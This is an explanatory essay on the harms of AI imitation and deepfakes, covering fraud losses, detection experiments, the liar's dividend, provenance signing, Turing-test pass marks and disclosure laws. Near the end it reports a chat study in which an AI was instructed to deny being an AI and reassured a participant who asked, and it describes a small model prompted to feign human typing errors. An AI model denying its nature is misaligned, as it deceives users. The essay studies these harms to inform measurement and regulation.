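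Complaints that mention AI report an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. Most of the difference comes from the large share of investment frauds, which cause large losses with or without AI, so it is weak evidence that better imitations bring in more money. Within other types of fraud, there is no consistent pattern. Victims of technical-support fraud who mentioned AI lost about $34,000 on average, compared with $45,000 for all victims of that fraud. For romance and family-emergency fraud, the average was $30,000 where AI was mentioned and $40,000 overall. For business email compromise, the average was higher where AI was mentioned, at $224,000 compared with $123,000 overall, but the AI figure is based on only 135 complaints.

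### The deceptions nobody discovers

These cases are on record because somebody discovered them. If, for example, people discover 80% of crude fakes and 10% of perfect ones, and criminals use both equally often, the record will contain eight crude fakes for every perfect one. People who hold the threshold view could therefore object that a list of known cases makes quality seem less important than it is.

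The objection has some experimental support. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, 32.9% of people who watched a deepfake among other videos, without any warning, noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of people who watched only genuine videos. Viewers' suspicions were therefore no help in identifying the deepfake. If viewers had been the only source of reports, it would have gone unrecorded or been lost among false alarms.

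How much this matters depends on the crime. A theft usually comes to light however good the fake was, because the money is missing. The Arup employee discovered the fraud by speaking to head office, and would have done so even if the video had been perfect. The record of large financial frauds therefore probably omits few successful ones, though some companies keep quiet to protect their reputation. But the record may not show that AI was used, since a victim of a perfect clone could believe that a real person made the call.

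Deceptions that leave no obvious loss are much easier to miss. An impostor who gets a job and does it competently may never be detected, and neither may an invented supporter in a political discussion. The mismatched lips and coughs described in complaints to the FBI came from interviews that somebody found suspicious. Applicants with better software may have been hired. The known cases of infiltration and covert influence are therefore a poor guide to how good the best imitations are.

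The record also has gaps for crude fakes. People who hang up on a bad voice clone rarely report it, so nobody can calculate what share of crude attempts succeed. Journalists are more interested in a $25 million video call than in a clumsy fake that cost somebody $300. Victims may also remember an imitation as better than it was, because falling for a perfect copy of a daughter's voice is less embarrassing than falling for a stranger crying. These problems would make successful AI fakes look more convincing than they usually are, so the record isn't biased only in favour of the first-glance view.

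## What further harm would perfect imitation bring?

Most of the frauds on record succeeded with imitations that a careful person could have exposed, so a perfect imitation would often have changed little for the victim. A better argument for the threshold view is that nobody could detect a perfect imitation and warn others, as an expert, a journalist or a suspicious colleague may do even after a flawed one has fooled its target.

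### The argument from careful observers

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Rini (2020) explains that recordings correct false statements, as when a White House tape proved that President Nixon had lied about Watergate, and discourage people from lying about public events, because somebody may have filmed them. Rini fears that both benefits will fade once people know that any recording could be fake. A recording would then be only as reliable as the person who supplied it, much like a painting. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini adds that when Photoshop made photographs easy to alter, people could still rely on video and audio, but there may be nothing left to rely on after those.

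Applied to full indistinguishability, the argument has four steps:

1. While fakes have flaws, some people can find them.
2. Those people protect others by warning them, correcting the record and settling disputes.
3. Once fakes are fully indistinguishable, nobody can find a flaw, so this protection ends.
4. Nothing else protects people as well.

If all of this is right, harm should jump when the last flaw disappears, even if fakes were good enough to fool most victims long before then.

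Some people can still find flaws. Russell's experienced readers were almost never wrong about articles by 2024 models. Whether such people can protect others depends largely on timing. A parent who hears a cloned voice on the phone is usually alone, so it doesn't help that an audio expert could have recognised the clone.

Many people see a public fake, but Rini notes that corrections rarely reach as many people as the original and that people often believe them less readily. Even a clear label can get lost. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) describes an AI-made recording from March 2024 in which a Sudanese paramilitary commander seemed to conspire with civilian politicians. A member of the public made the recording, and it came with a statement that it was AI-generated, but others later shared it as authentic and national television helped to spread it.

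As a rough estimate, if a correction halves a fake's influence, as a warning did in one of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, but reaches only 40% of the people who saw the fake, it removes 20% of the total influence. A fake that nobody could debunk would then have 25% more influence than a flawed one. That is a serious increase, but the flawed fake would already have most of the influence of the perfect one.

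Some corrections would also still work against perfect fakes, because people can often expose a fake without finding a flaw in it. The fire service could have denied that there was an explosion at the Pentagon however good the picture was. Many people also reject fakes for reasons unrelated to their quality. Mohamed studied 106 popular comments on a post containing a cloned conversation in which the head of Sudan's army seemed to order an attack on civilians. About 82% of the comments expressed distrust. Only a tenth of the reasons for distrust concerned AI, while 37% concerned the person who had posted the recording. Most of these commenters would probably have rejected a perfect clone too, and perhaps a genuine recording from the same source.

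### Photographs as evidence

Careful observers can do more good when they see a fake before anyone acts on it, as they can in a court or an insurance office. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested how well people and AI models judge the kinds of photographs used to settle everyday disputes. They collected 200 real pictures of things like dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. A language model described each picture, and six image generators each made a fake from every description, for 1,200 fakes in all. The researchers did not pick out the best ones. They asked 136 adults with no forensic training to judge ten real and ten fake pictures each.

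| Who judged | Real photographs accepted | All fakes recognised | Fakes from Gemini 3 Pro Image recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2% | 65.4% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 57.8% | 14.0% |
| Average of four AI models | 100% | 44.1% | 5.9% |
| Best of three purpose-built detectors | at least 97.5% | 9.2% | 11.0% |

People identified 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes from the two strongest generators, which Tan and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from chance. But people called only 35.8% of the real photographs fake, so they could still tell the difference slightly, with a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4. An unbiased judge with that sensitivity would be right about 57% of the time, so these pictures are nearly, but not fully, indistinguishable from real photographs for ordinary people.

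Two minutes of attention was often not enough to judge a picture correctly. Participants were right 72.0% of the time on their fastest judgments, which took about 12 seconds, and 60.6% of the time on their slowest, which took about two minutes. They probably spent longest on the hardest pictures, so the difference doesn't show that looking longer made them less accurate.

Knowledge of everyday life sometimes helped participants spot a fake when the picture had no visible flaws. One participant rejected a fake photograph of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would put them on the same plate. All four AI models confidently judged it real. A generator could make that mistake even in a visually flawless image, so perfect false evidence needs a believable story as well as a believable picture. But a forger can avoid the mistake by choosing a more sensible scene.

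The experiment was more like an online refund claim than a trial, because participants saw small pictures that they couldn't enlarge and had no witnesses or case files. Courts have both, and Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky argue in *Deepest Fakes* (2026) that courts could cope even with fakes that match genuine recordings in every respect. Courts already deal with witnesses who might lie by letting each side challenge the evidence and compare it with the circumstances, and they could treat recordings the same way. Starling Lab (2026) points out that courts already had to deal with fake double-exposed photographs in the 1860s.

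This is a good answer for a trial where both sides have lawyers and plenty of time. It's less useful in a dispute over a $30 refund, where questioning a witness would cost more than the claim is worth. Tan and colleagues cite reports of customers who allegedly sent shops AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods, and of shopping platforms that couldn't tell whether the pictures were real. The photograph may be the only evidence in such cases, so a perfect fake would leave nothing to examine.

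### Checks that don't depend on human perception

Lyu expects the main defence to shift from human judgment to forensic software and signed records of where a file came from. Even when no person can recognise a fake, software may still detect it from traces in the file.

However, their performance in 2026 is very uneven. Detectors did well on portraits and voices in some of the experiments described earlier, but the three purpose-built ones that Tan and colleagues tested missed more than 90% of the fake evidence. These detectors were several years old, and newer ones might do better. But Diamantis and colleagues warn that a newly discovered flaw in deepfakes may not last. For example, soon after researchers noticed unnatural blinking, newer deepfakes no longer had it.

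The general AI models in Tan's test were more useful than their low scores suggest. None of them labelled any of the 200 real photographs fake, so an insurer could take it seriously when one of them flags a picture. But they labelled too few pictures fake. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence ratings ranked a fake as more suspicious than a real picture 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people, so a lower threshold could have caught more fakes, though it would have mislabelled some real pictures. Using people and models together would still leave errors, because both were wrong about the same 15.2% of the pictures.

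Signed records can instead help people prove that something is genuine. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or program attaches a cryptographic record of a file's origin, which anyone can check later. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report in *Industrialized Deception* that the standard has covered live video and plain text since December 2025, and that Google has built it into its Pixel cameras. But coverage is still partial, so a missing record doesn't prove that a picture is fake. Tan and colleagues note that some commercial image generators don't follow the standard, and that people can run open models on their own computers without adding any mark.

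As Loth and colleagues explain, a valid record establishes who signed a file, not whether its contents are true, so a signed video of a staged event would pass the check. Signed files also don't help a parent who gets an ordinary phone call.

Call-backs and shared passwords work better in that situation because neither depends on how the caller sounds. In the earlier table, a fake voice with a d′ of 1 fools 91% of trusting people, and a perfect one fools 99%. Suppose 80% of people always ring a relative back on a known number before sending money, and that doing so always exposes the fraud. The share of people at risk then falls to about 18% for the flawed fake and 20% for the perfect one, so calling back protects far more people than flaws in the voice do.

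It is hard to get people to check who they are talking to when they are under pressure. The Arup employee and Sharon Brightwell's family checked only after the money had gone. The Ferrari executive checked in time, but only because the voice sounded slightly wrong. With a perfect clone, the executive might not have checked unless company rules required it for every confidential deal, which is a good reason to make such checks routine. The checks also need an existing relationship, so they can't help someone judge a stranger on a dating site or a video from a war zone.

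### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes can also help liars who never make one, by letting them dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this advantage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a question of probability, in which a denial becomes more credible as people come to believe that fakes are more common.

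Suppose people think that 10% of damaging recordings are fake. If experts catch 80% of fakes and wrongly reject 5% of genuine recordings, a recording that passes their inspection has only a 2.3% chance of being fake. If fakes are perfect, experts can't tell them from genuine recordings, so the chance stays at 10% after an inspection. Anyone who wrongly believes that fakes are perfect will also keep their estimate at 10%, because they have no reason to listen to the experts. Liars who call genuine recordings fake can therefore benefit before the technology is good enough to justify the public's doubts.

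This happened in Gabon in late 2018, when deepfakes were still crude. President Ali Bongo appeared in a video after months of illness, and some of his opponents claimed it was a deepfake. Rini thinks this is unlikely, but the accusation contributed to an attempted coup. The encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend* cites a New York Times report from March 2026, during the war in Iran, about a "proof of life" video that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted while AI was making people doubt what was real.

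Experiments suggest that false denials can work, though the results for video are mixed. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* describes American experiments on real political scandals. Among people who read about a scandal, 44% said they would not support the politician. When the politician called the story misinformation, that share fell to 32–34%. The claim made no significant difference among people who had seen the scandal on video, although the researchers' latest study suggested that this might change as people hear more about deepfakes.

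Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find an effect with video. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement, supposedly from the politician, that either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim were more likely to think the video was manipulated, and they rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology.

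The benefit of lying is probably smaller than this gap suggests, because an apology confirms the accusation and the experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing. Only about a sixth of the gap came from people doubting the video, according to an exploratory analysis. More worryingly, participants who read an apology still rated one of the videos 4.1 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant "undecided", so they were unsure whether a real video was genuine even though the politician seemed to have admitted to it.

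In the Sudanese case, in mid-2023, a politician dismissed an authentic leaked recording of a private conversation as AI-generated. Of 105 popular comments that Mohamed analysed, 91.4% distrusted the denial and only 1.9% accepted it, though popular comments aren't a representative sample and the politician already had a bad reputation. Many argued that AI couldn't yet imitate overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. That argument gets weaker every year, and nobody could make it if AI could imitate people perfectly.

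A denial can be useful even if it persuades nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that a commander facing the International Criminal Court could call a genuine video fake to delay the case and force a costly dispute between experts. Diamantis and colleagues found several American cases in which someone raised the possibility of a deepfake, but judges have so far been sceptical.

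Signing recordings would make the signed ones much harder to deny, but the unsigned ones easier to deny. The table is based on three assumptions: 10% of recordings are fake, nobody can forge a signature, and nobody can recognise a fake by looking or listening.

| Share of genuine recordings with a signature | Chance that an unsigned recording is fake |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
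| 99% | 92% |

This would most harm people who have good reasons not to sign their recordings. Loth and colleagues note that the records can reveal a person's identity or location, which is dangerous for activists and whistleblowers. If nearly everyone else signed their recordings, viewers would think a whistleblower's genuine but unsigned video was probably fake.

### Real people under suspicion

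Ordinary people can also lose out when others doubt what is real. Participants in Tan's experiment called 51.3% of genuine receipts fake, often because of creases and uneven printing that real receipts have. A customer with a crumpled receipt might therefore struggle to get a legitimate refund. Diamantis and colleagues mention a British politician who was accused of being AI-generated during the 2024 election but turned out to be a real person.

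Authors face a similar problem. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) used a language model to analyse 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers. The model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%) as suggesting that AI had written the book, although two of them made no such claim. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and under 6% in each of the seven other categories.

Some of these accusations may well be true, and Dibia doesn't try to establish who wrote the books. But two of the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so the accusations against them were almost certainly wrong. Seven of the 36 reviews that made an accusation included no evidence. Other reviewers cited bad grammar, which Russell's experienced readers had treated as a sign of a human author. One reviewer wrote that a book was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's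 first language". People who write in a second language may therefore be especially likely to face such accusations.

Reviewers also explained a book's faults differently depending on its subject. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% blamed AI when the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% when it was about history, gardening or self-help. The categories differ in other ways, and some may contain more AI-written books, but a human author who writes about AI seems more likely to be suspected.

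Dibia found no sign that the accusations hurt a book's position on the bestseller lists. The median rank was 5.5 for accused books and 7 for the others. But every book in the sample was already a bestseller, so the comparison leaves out any book that suspicion kept off the lists. It also can't measure damage to an author's reputation.

Reviewers already make these accusations on very weak evidence, so perfect imitation would mainly make them harder to refute. At present, an accused author could ask skilled readers like those Russell studied to examine the text, since they rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. If AI writing became fully indistinguishable, examining the text couldn't clear anyone. The author would need drafts, notes or witnesses, which many people don't have.

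### Where perfection would matter most

Harm would increase most in disputes that depend on a single recording, picture or text, with no witness, signature or earlier draft to support it. Disputes over small insurance claims, anonymous leaks and accusations against authors can all be of this kind. Experts can sometimes settle them now, but couldn't if fakes were perfect. Impostors who must deceive many people or keep up an act for months, such as fake employees, would also benefit a great deal.

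Frauds that rely on a short, private call would change much less, since most trusting people already miss the fakes, and those who call back to check are safe however good the imitation is. Sexual deepfakes would also do much the same harm as they do now, although victims would find it harder to prove to an employer that a picture was fake.

The liar's dividend grows with what people believe about AI, so it fits neither pattern. Headlines saying that nobody can tell real from fake may increase it years before they are true. While experts can still tell the difference, they can show that a particular denial is false, but people who exaggerate how good fakes have become make that evidence easier to ignore.

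## What should tests and laws measure to track harm?

The headline claim that nobody can tell AI from a human usually rests on an experiment in which judges scored close to 50%. Such a score is poor evidence about harm because it depends on how many judgments the researchers collected and what the judges knew, and it doesn't measure what people would have done next. Lawmakers writing a rule that applies when an AI misleads people similarly need a standard for how many people it must mislead and how careful those people are.

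### Why a score near 50% proves little

Suppose judges hear equal numbers of real and artificial voices and get 50 out of 100 judgments right. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.098

The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. For an unbiased judge, 60% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, roughly what reviewers achieved with crisis videos from Seedance 2.0. An experiment of this size therefore can't distinguish a perfect fake from some imperfect ones that already exist.

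Researchers often test whether people's accuracy differs significantly from 50% and, if it doesn't, conclude that people can't tell AI from humans. But a small experiment can miss a real difference. If true accuracy is 57%, an experiment with 100 judgments will fail to detect it about three times in four. Loth and colleagues drew this kind of conclusion about AI-written news, although they had very few human texts for comparison.

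Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, researchers set the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then have to show that the true difference is smaller. If they allow five percentage points either side of 50% accuracy, they run two tests, one to rule out an accuracy of 55% or more and the other to rule out 45% or less. They succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. Drug regulators use the same method to decide whether a generic medicine matches the original.

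The 100 judgments above would fail to demonstrate equivalence because their 90% interval runs from about 42% to 58%. The table shows how many independent judgments researchers would need for an 80% chance of demonstrating it if people were guessing.

| Tolerated difference from 50% | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 210 |
| 5 points | about 860 |
| 2 points | about 5,400 |

Experiments in which each person judges many items need more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

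The right tolerance depends on whom the fake has to fool. Someone who doubts only 1 genuine caller in 100 would accept a perfect fake 99% of the time and a fake with a d′ of 1.1 about 89% of the time. Unbiased judges would correctly identify the less convincing fake 71% of the time, so it would fail any test that requires their accuracy to be equivalent to guessing. Yet it would fool the trusting person about nine-tenths as often as the perfect fake.

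For a public video, allowing viewers to score even five points above chance may be too generous. If 101 people judge the video independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. Real viewers tend to make the same mistakes, so a real majority would be right less often than this. Still, a claim that nobody could expose a fake needs a much stricter test than a claim that it would fool someone on the phone.

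### Rival pass marks for the Turing test

Turing predicted that interrogators would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) point out in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that later writers turned this forecast into a pass mark. They attribute a different rule to Jones and Bergen, under which a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%.

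Under that rule, a machine that won only 2 games out of 10 would pass, while one that won 460 out of 1,000 would fail. The first passes because judges guessing at random would produce a result that low or lower about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. Jones and Bergen ran enough games that this doesn't matter much, but a company that wanted its chatbot to pass could run a small test.

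A third standard is parity with humans, which is closest to the comparison Turing originally proposed. When interrogators compare two witnesses side by side, parity means a win rate of 50%. When they judge one witness at a time, it means they judge the AI to be human as often as they do real people. In a one-at-a-time test, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time, so GPT-4 would pass the 30% and 50% marks but fall short of parity.

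Rahimov and colleagues overlook this difference when they object to the same result. They argue that a machine can never be better than a human at being human, so a score above 50% shows the researchers ran the experiment badly. The argument doesn't apply to GPT-4's score, because 50% has no special meaning when people judge one witness at a time.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its side-by-side games against real people, whereas they would pick a perfect copy of a person half the time. Careless judges or unmotivated human witnesses could contribute to such a score, but a well-run test could also produce it if the machine fits people's idea of a human better than real humans do.

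To track harm, it is more useful to test whether an AI is at least nearly as convincing as a real person (a non-inferiority test) than whether the two are about equally convincing (an equivalence test). GPT-4.5 would pass the first test but fail the second, because it is more convincing than a real person and an equivalence test counts that as a difference.

Rahimov and colleagues' own experiments illustrate how much passing as human depends on the test conditions. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, and told it to write like a person with quirks and typing errors. In a two-minute chat with a single partner, 18 of 41 people (44%) identified it as an AI. In a five-minute test with a human and the AI side by side, 22 of 31 (71%) did. People in the second test also had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. They earned a bonus for the right answer, and the human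 witness earned one too.

The two scores are not directly comparable, because every partner in the short test was an AI. Anyone who always answered "AI" would have scored 100% in that test, whereas guessing in the longer test gives 50%. The results may not conflict. A 71% score in a side-by-side choice implies a d′ of about 0.8, and an unbiased judge with that sensitivity would mistake the AI for a human about 35% of the time when seeing it alone. In the short test 56% of people did so, which could mean that they leaned towards answering "human", had too little time, or both. The same small model would pass one test and fail the other, so a company could choose which result to publish.

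### What a test of harm should record

One large benchmark of Turing-like tests, covering language and vision, measures imitation well but is a poor guide to danger. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) compared people and AI models on six tasks, including conversation, captioning a picture, and naming its main colour. By 2025, the benchmark had grown to 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 37 AI models, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*. Its main measure, imitation detectability, averages the share of human answers that judges call human and the share of AI answers that they call AI. The score runs from 0.5 for a perfect imitator to 1 when judges are always right.

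The benchmark results are weak evidence for the institute's conclusion that fraud and impersonation are now plausible on a large scale, though the conclusion may be true. Judges knew they were looking for AI, half of the answers came from machines, and nobody had to decide whether to reply, click or pay. The benchmark also tests whether a model names colours as a person would, which is of little use in fraud.

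Zhang and colleagues found that the medium and the judge's role could change the result. Judges who read finished conversations in the 2022 version correctly labelled the AI speakers only 47% of the time and the human speakers 66% of the time. ChatGPT 3.5 was among the better imitators. But when judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 side by side, limited to between 1 and 20 exchanges, they identified the AI every time. A test that reports only one of these scores would misrepresent the danger of either scam calls, where the victim can ask questions, or forwarded screenshots, where the reader can't.

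Loth and colleagues' method comes closer to measuring harm, because it records separately who people think wrote a text and whether they believe it. The texts included true and false reports by both people and machines. A single question about whether an item is "real or fake" would confuse who wrote it with whether it is true.

They also found two kinds of participant, whom they call sceptics and believers. Sceptics gave everything low ratings, whoever wrote it, while believers trusted most of it. In the extreme case, where half of a population accepts every message and the other half rejects them all, the average score would be 50%, but a fraudster would fool the same half every time. Tests should therefore report how results vary between people as well as the average.

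Loth and colleagues still measured what people believed rather than what they did. They also warn that accuracy declined after about 30 texts, a fatigue that someone who gets one important message doesn't have. A test meant to track harm would record what people did, such as replying, checking with someone or sending money. It would also record whether they had a warning, how long they had, how long they took, what share of the items was fake, and the medium used.

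A measure of harm should also include the cost per contact. Suppose a crude chatbot costs 1 cent per conversation and persuades 1% of people, while a polished one costs 10 cents and persuades 3%. Each dollar spent yields an average of one victim with the crude chatbot and 0.3 with the polished one. The crude one is more dangerous if the fraudster has plenty of people to contact, and the polished one is more dangerous if the list is short. A ranking of models by how often they pass as human would put the polished one first in both cases.

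### Testing people who expect nothing

No experiment described so far compares a crude and a polished imitation on the same unsuspecting people, although such a comparison would be the most direct way to decide between the threshold view and the first-glance view. A large employer could run such an experiment with its own staff. Months beforehand, employees would agree to receive simulated approaches at unannounced times. Researchers would randomly divide those who agreed into four groups and leave each person the same 20-second voice message, asking them to open an internal web page and enter a made-up code.

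Only the voice would differ between groups. One group would hear a crude clone of a senior manager's voice, made with the manager's consent, and another would hear the best clone available. A third would hear a recording of the manager reading the script, which serves as a perfect imitation. The fourth would hear a stranger claiming to be the manager, which would show how many people comply regardless of how the voice sounds.

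Researchers would count how many people entered the code, ignored the message, reported it or rang the manager to check. Afterwards, they would ask everyone whether they thought the voice was real, to compare judgments with actions. Suppose 8% comply with the stranger and 20% with the real manager. If 17% comply with the crude clone and 19% with the polished one, the first-glance view is right for this kind of message. If the figures are 9% and 11%, most of the harm comes with the last improvements, as the threshold view predicts.

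The experiment would need roughly 1,100 people in each of its four groups, or 4,400 in all, to show that two groups differ by less than five percentage points when about 20% comply. By comparison, 22 people finished the week-long chat study. Researchers would also have to use the same script throughout, because changing the story can affect people's responses more than changing the voice.

Ethical rules would limit what such a trial could establish. Research ethics committees generally allow deception only if an honest design couldn't answer the question, the risk is small and participants get an explanation afterwards. Researchers therefore couldn't call parents in the voice of their sobbing child, so the trial couldn't cover the situation in which fear may matter most. They also couldn't take anyone's savings, and people are less careful when asked to enter a harmless code than when asked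 for money.

Asking employees to consent to simulated messages also gives them a mild warning, though its effect should fade over several months. Some may feel unable to refuse their employer, so managers should never learn who complied. The explanation would have to wait until the last message had gone out, because colleagues talk.

### Where laws draw the line

The EU's AI Act assumes that people need to know when they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people to design them to disclose that they are AI. Companies can omit the disclosure if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious in the circumstances that the system is an AI. The Act also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, unless the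 public uses them to report crimes.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the exception for "obvious" AI to cases where an average member of the likely audience has "almost no doubt left". They also distinguish warned from unwarned people, since someone who knows that chatbots exist may not recognise one in a conversation. An assistant sold only to professional programmers may qualify for the exception, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice decides the final interpretation.

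This is a first-glance rule, because the imagined observer must be nearly certain that they are dealing with a machine before it can skip disclosure. That requirement outweighs the fact that the observer is more careful than most people answering a message, which might otherwise favour the threshold view. Even ELIZA, which 22% of interrogators took for human, would probably have to disclose what it is.

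Under the guidelines, companies that rely on the exception are expected to show that users are obviously dealing with an AI, but there is no numerical test. A company could let users talk to the system without telling them it is an AI, then ask what they thought it was. If none of 59 users thought it was human, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar users would. To lower that limit to 1%, it would need 299 users with no mistakes.

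A different standard applies to deepfakes, which professional users of AI must label under Article 50(4). The Act defines a deepfake partly by whether it would falsely appear authentic or truthful "to a person". The European Commission says it may be enough for the content to mislead one part of the foreseeable audience, such as children or older people, even if it would not mislead an average person. A fake that most adults would recognise could therefore still need a label, though a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not.

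Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-made text, sound, images and video in a form that software can read, with exceptions such as standard editing. The rule doesn't depend on human perception, so it would remain useful even if fakes became perfect, and people who hold the threshold view have good reason to support it. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and the law firm Paul, Weiss gives 2 February 2027 as the date for making watermark detection work across different systems. Breaking any of these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

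The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, starts from the opposite assumption. The operator of a companion chatbot must give clear notice that it is an AI if "a reasonable person" would be misled into believing that they were talking to a human. Otherwise, adults need no notice. The operator must always tell users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is an AI, and remind them at least every three hours in continuing conversations. The law doesn't cover bots used only for customer service.

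SB 243 doesn't specify what share of users a chatbot must mislead before its operator has to give notice. If "a reasonable person" means a typical one, a chatbot could convince a large minority of users without requiring a notice. On that reading, the rule is closer to the threshold view than the EU's rule is. It still requires much less than full indistinguishability, because a reasonable user isn't an expert looking for flaws. Many people open a companion app knowing that it offers AI characters, and a court might decide that a reasonable person in that position isn't misled, however human the chatbot seems.

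That wording dates from 2025, and California has continued to legislate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analyses SB 300, a follow-up bill that the state Senate had passed 38 to 0. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed several further laws to protect children online in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions.

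The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, uses a more general standard from its 1983 policy statement. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers can be enough. When a company targets a particular group, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would react.

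The table applies each standard to an imitation that 20% of its adult audience believes is human or genuine. The results are interpretations, since none of the rules mentions a percentage.

| Rule | Likely result at 20% | Answer it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chatbots | Company must disclose | First-glance |
| EU AI Act, deepfakes | Label probably needed | First-glance, even for a susceptible minority |
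| California, companion chatbots | Notice probably not needed for adults | In between |
| Federal Trade Commission | Deceptive if it affects what those people do | First-glance, if it affects behaviour |

The Commission's standard comes closest to measuring harm, because it considers both how many people the practice misleads and whether this changes their behaviour. But it is vague, so a company can't know beforehand what counts as a significant minority. A trial like the one above could supply the missing evidence by measuring how many people act differently when they know an AI is speaking.

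Fraudsters will ignore disclosure rules, but rules for providers might still hinder them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should design their systems to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks. In the week-long chat study, the AI had instructions to deny being one, and a participant who asked was easily reassured. A commercial system that always answered this question truthfully would give suspicious people a useful check, although criminals could switch to models that don't.

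Disclosing that a sexual deepfake is fake also does little for the person it depicts, since much of the harm occurs even when viewers aren't deceived. A law against such images should therefore depend on whether that person consented.
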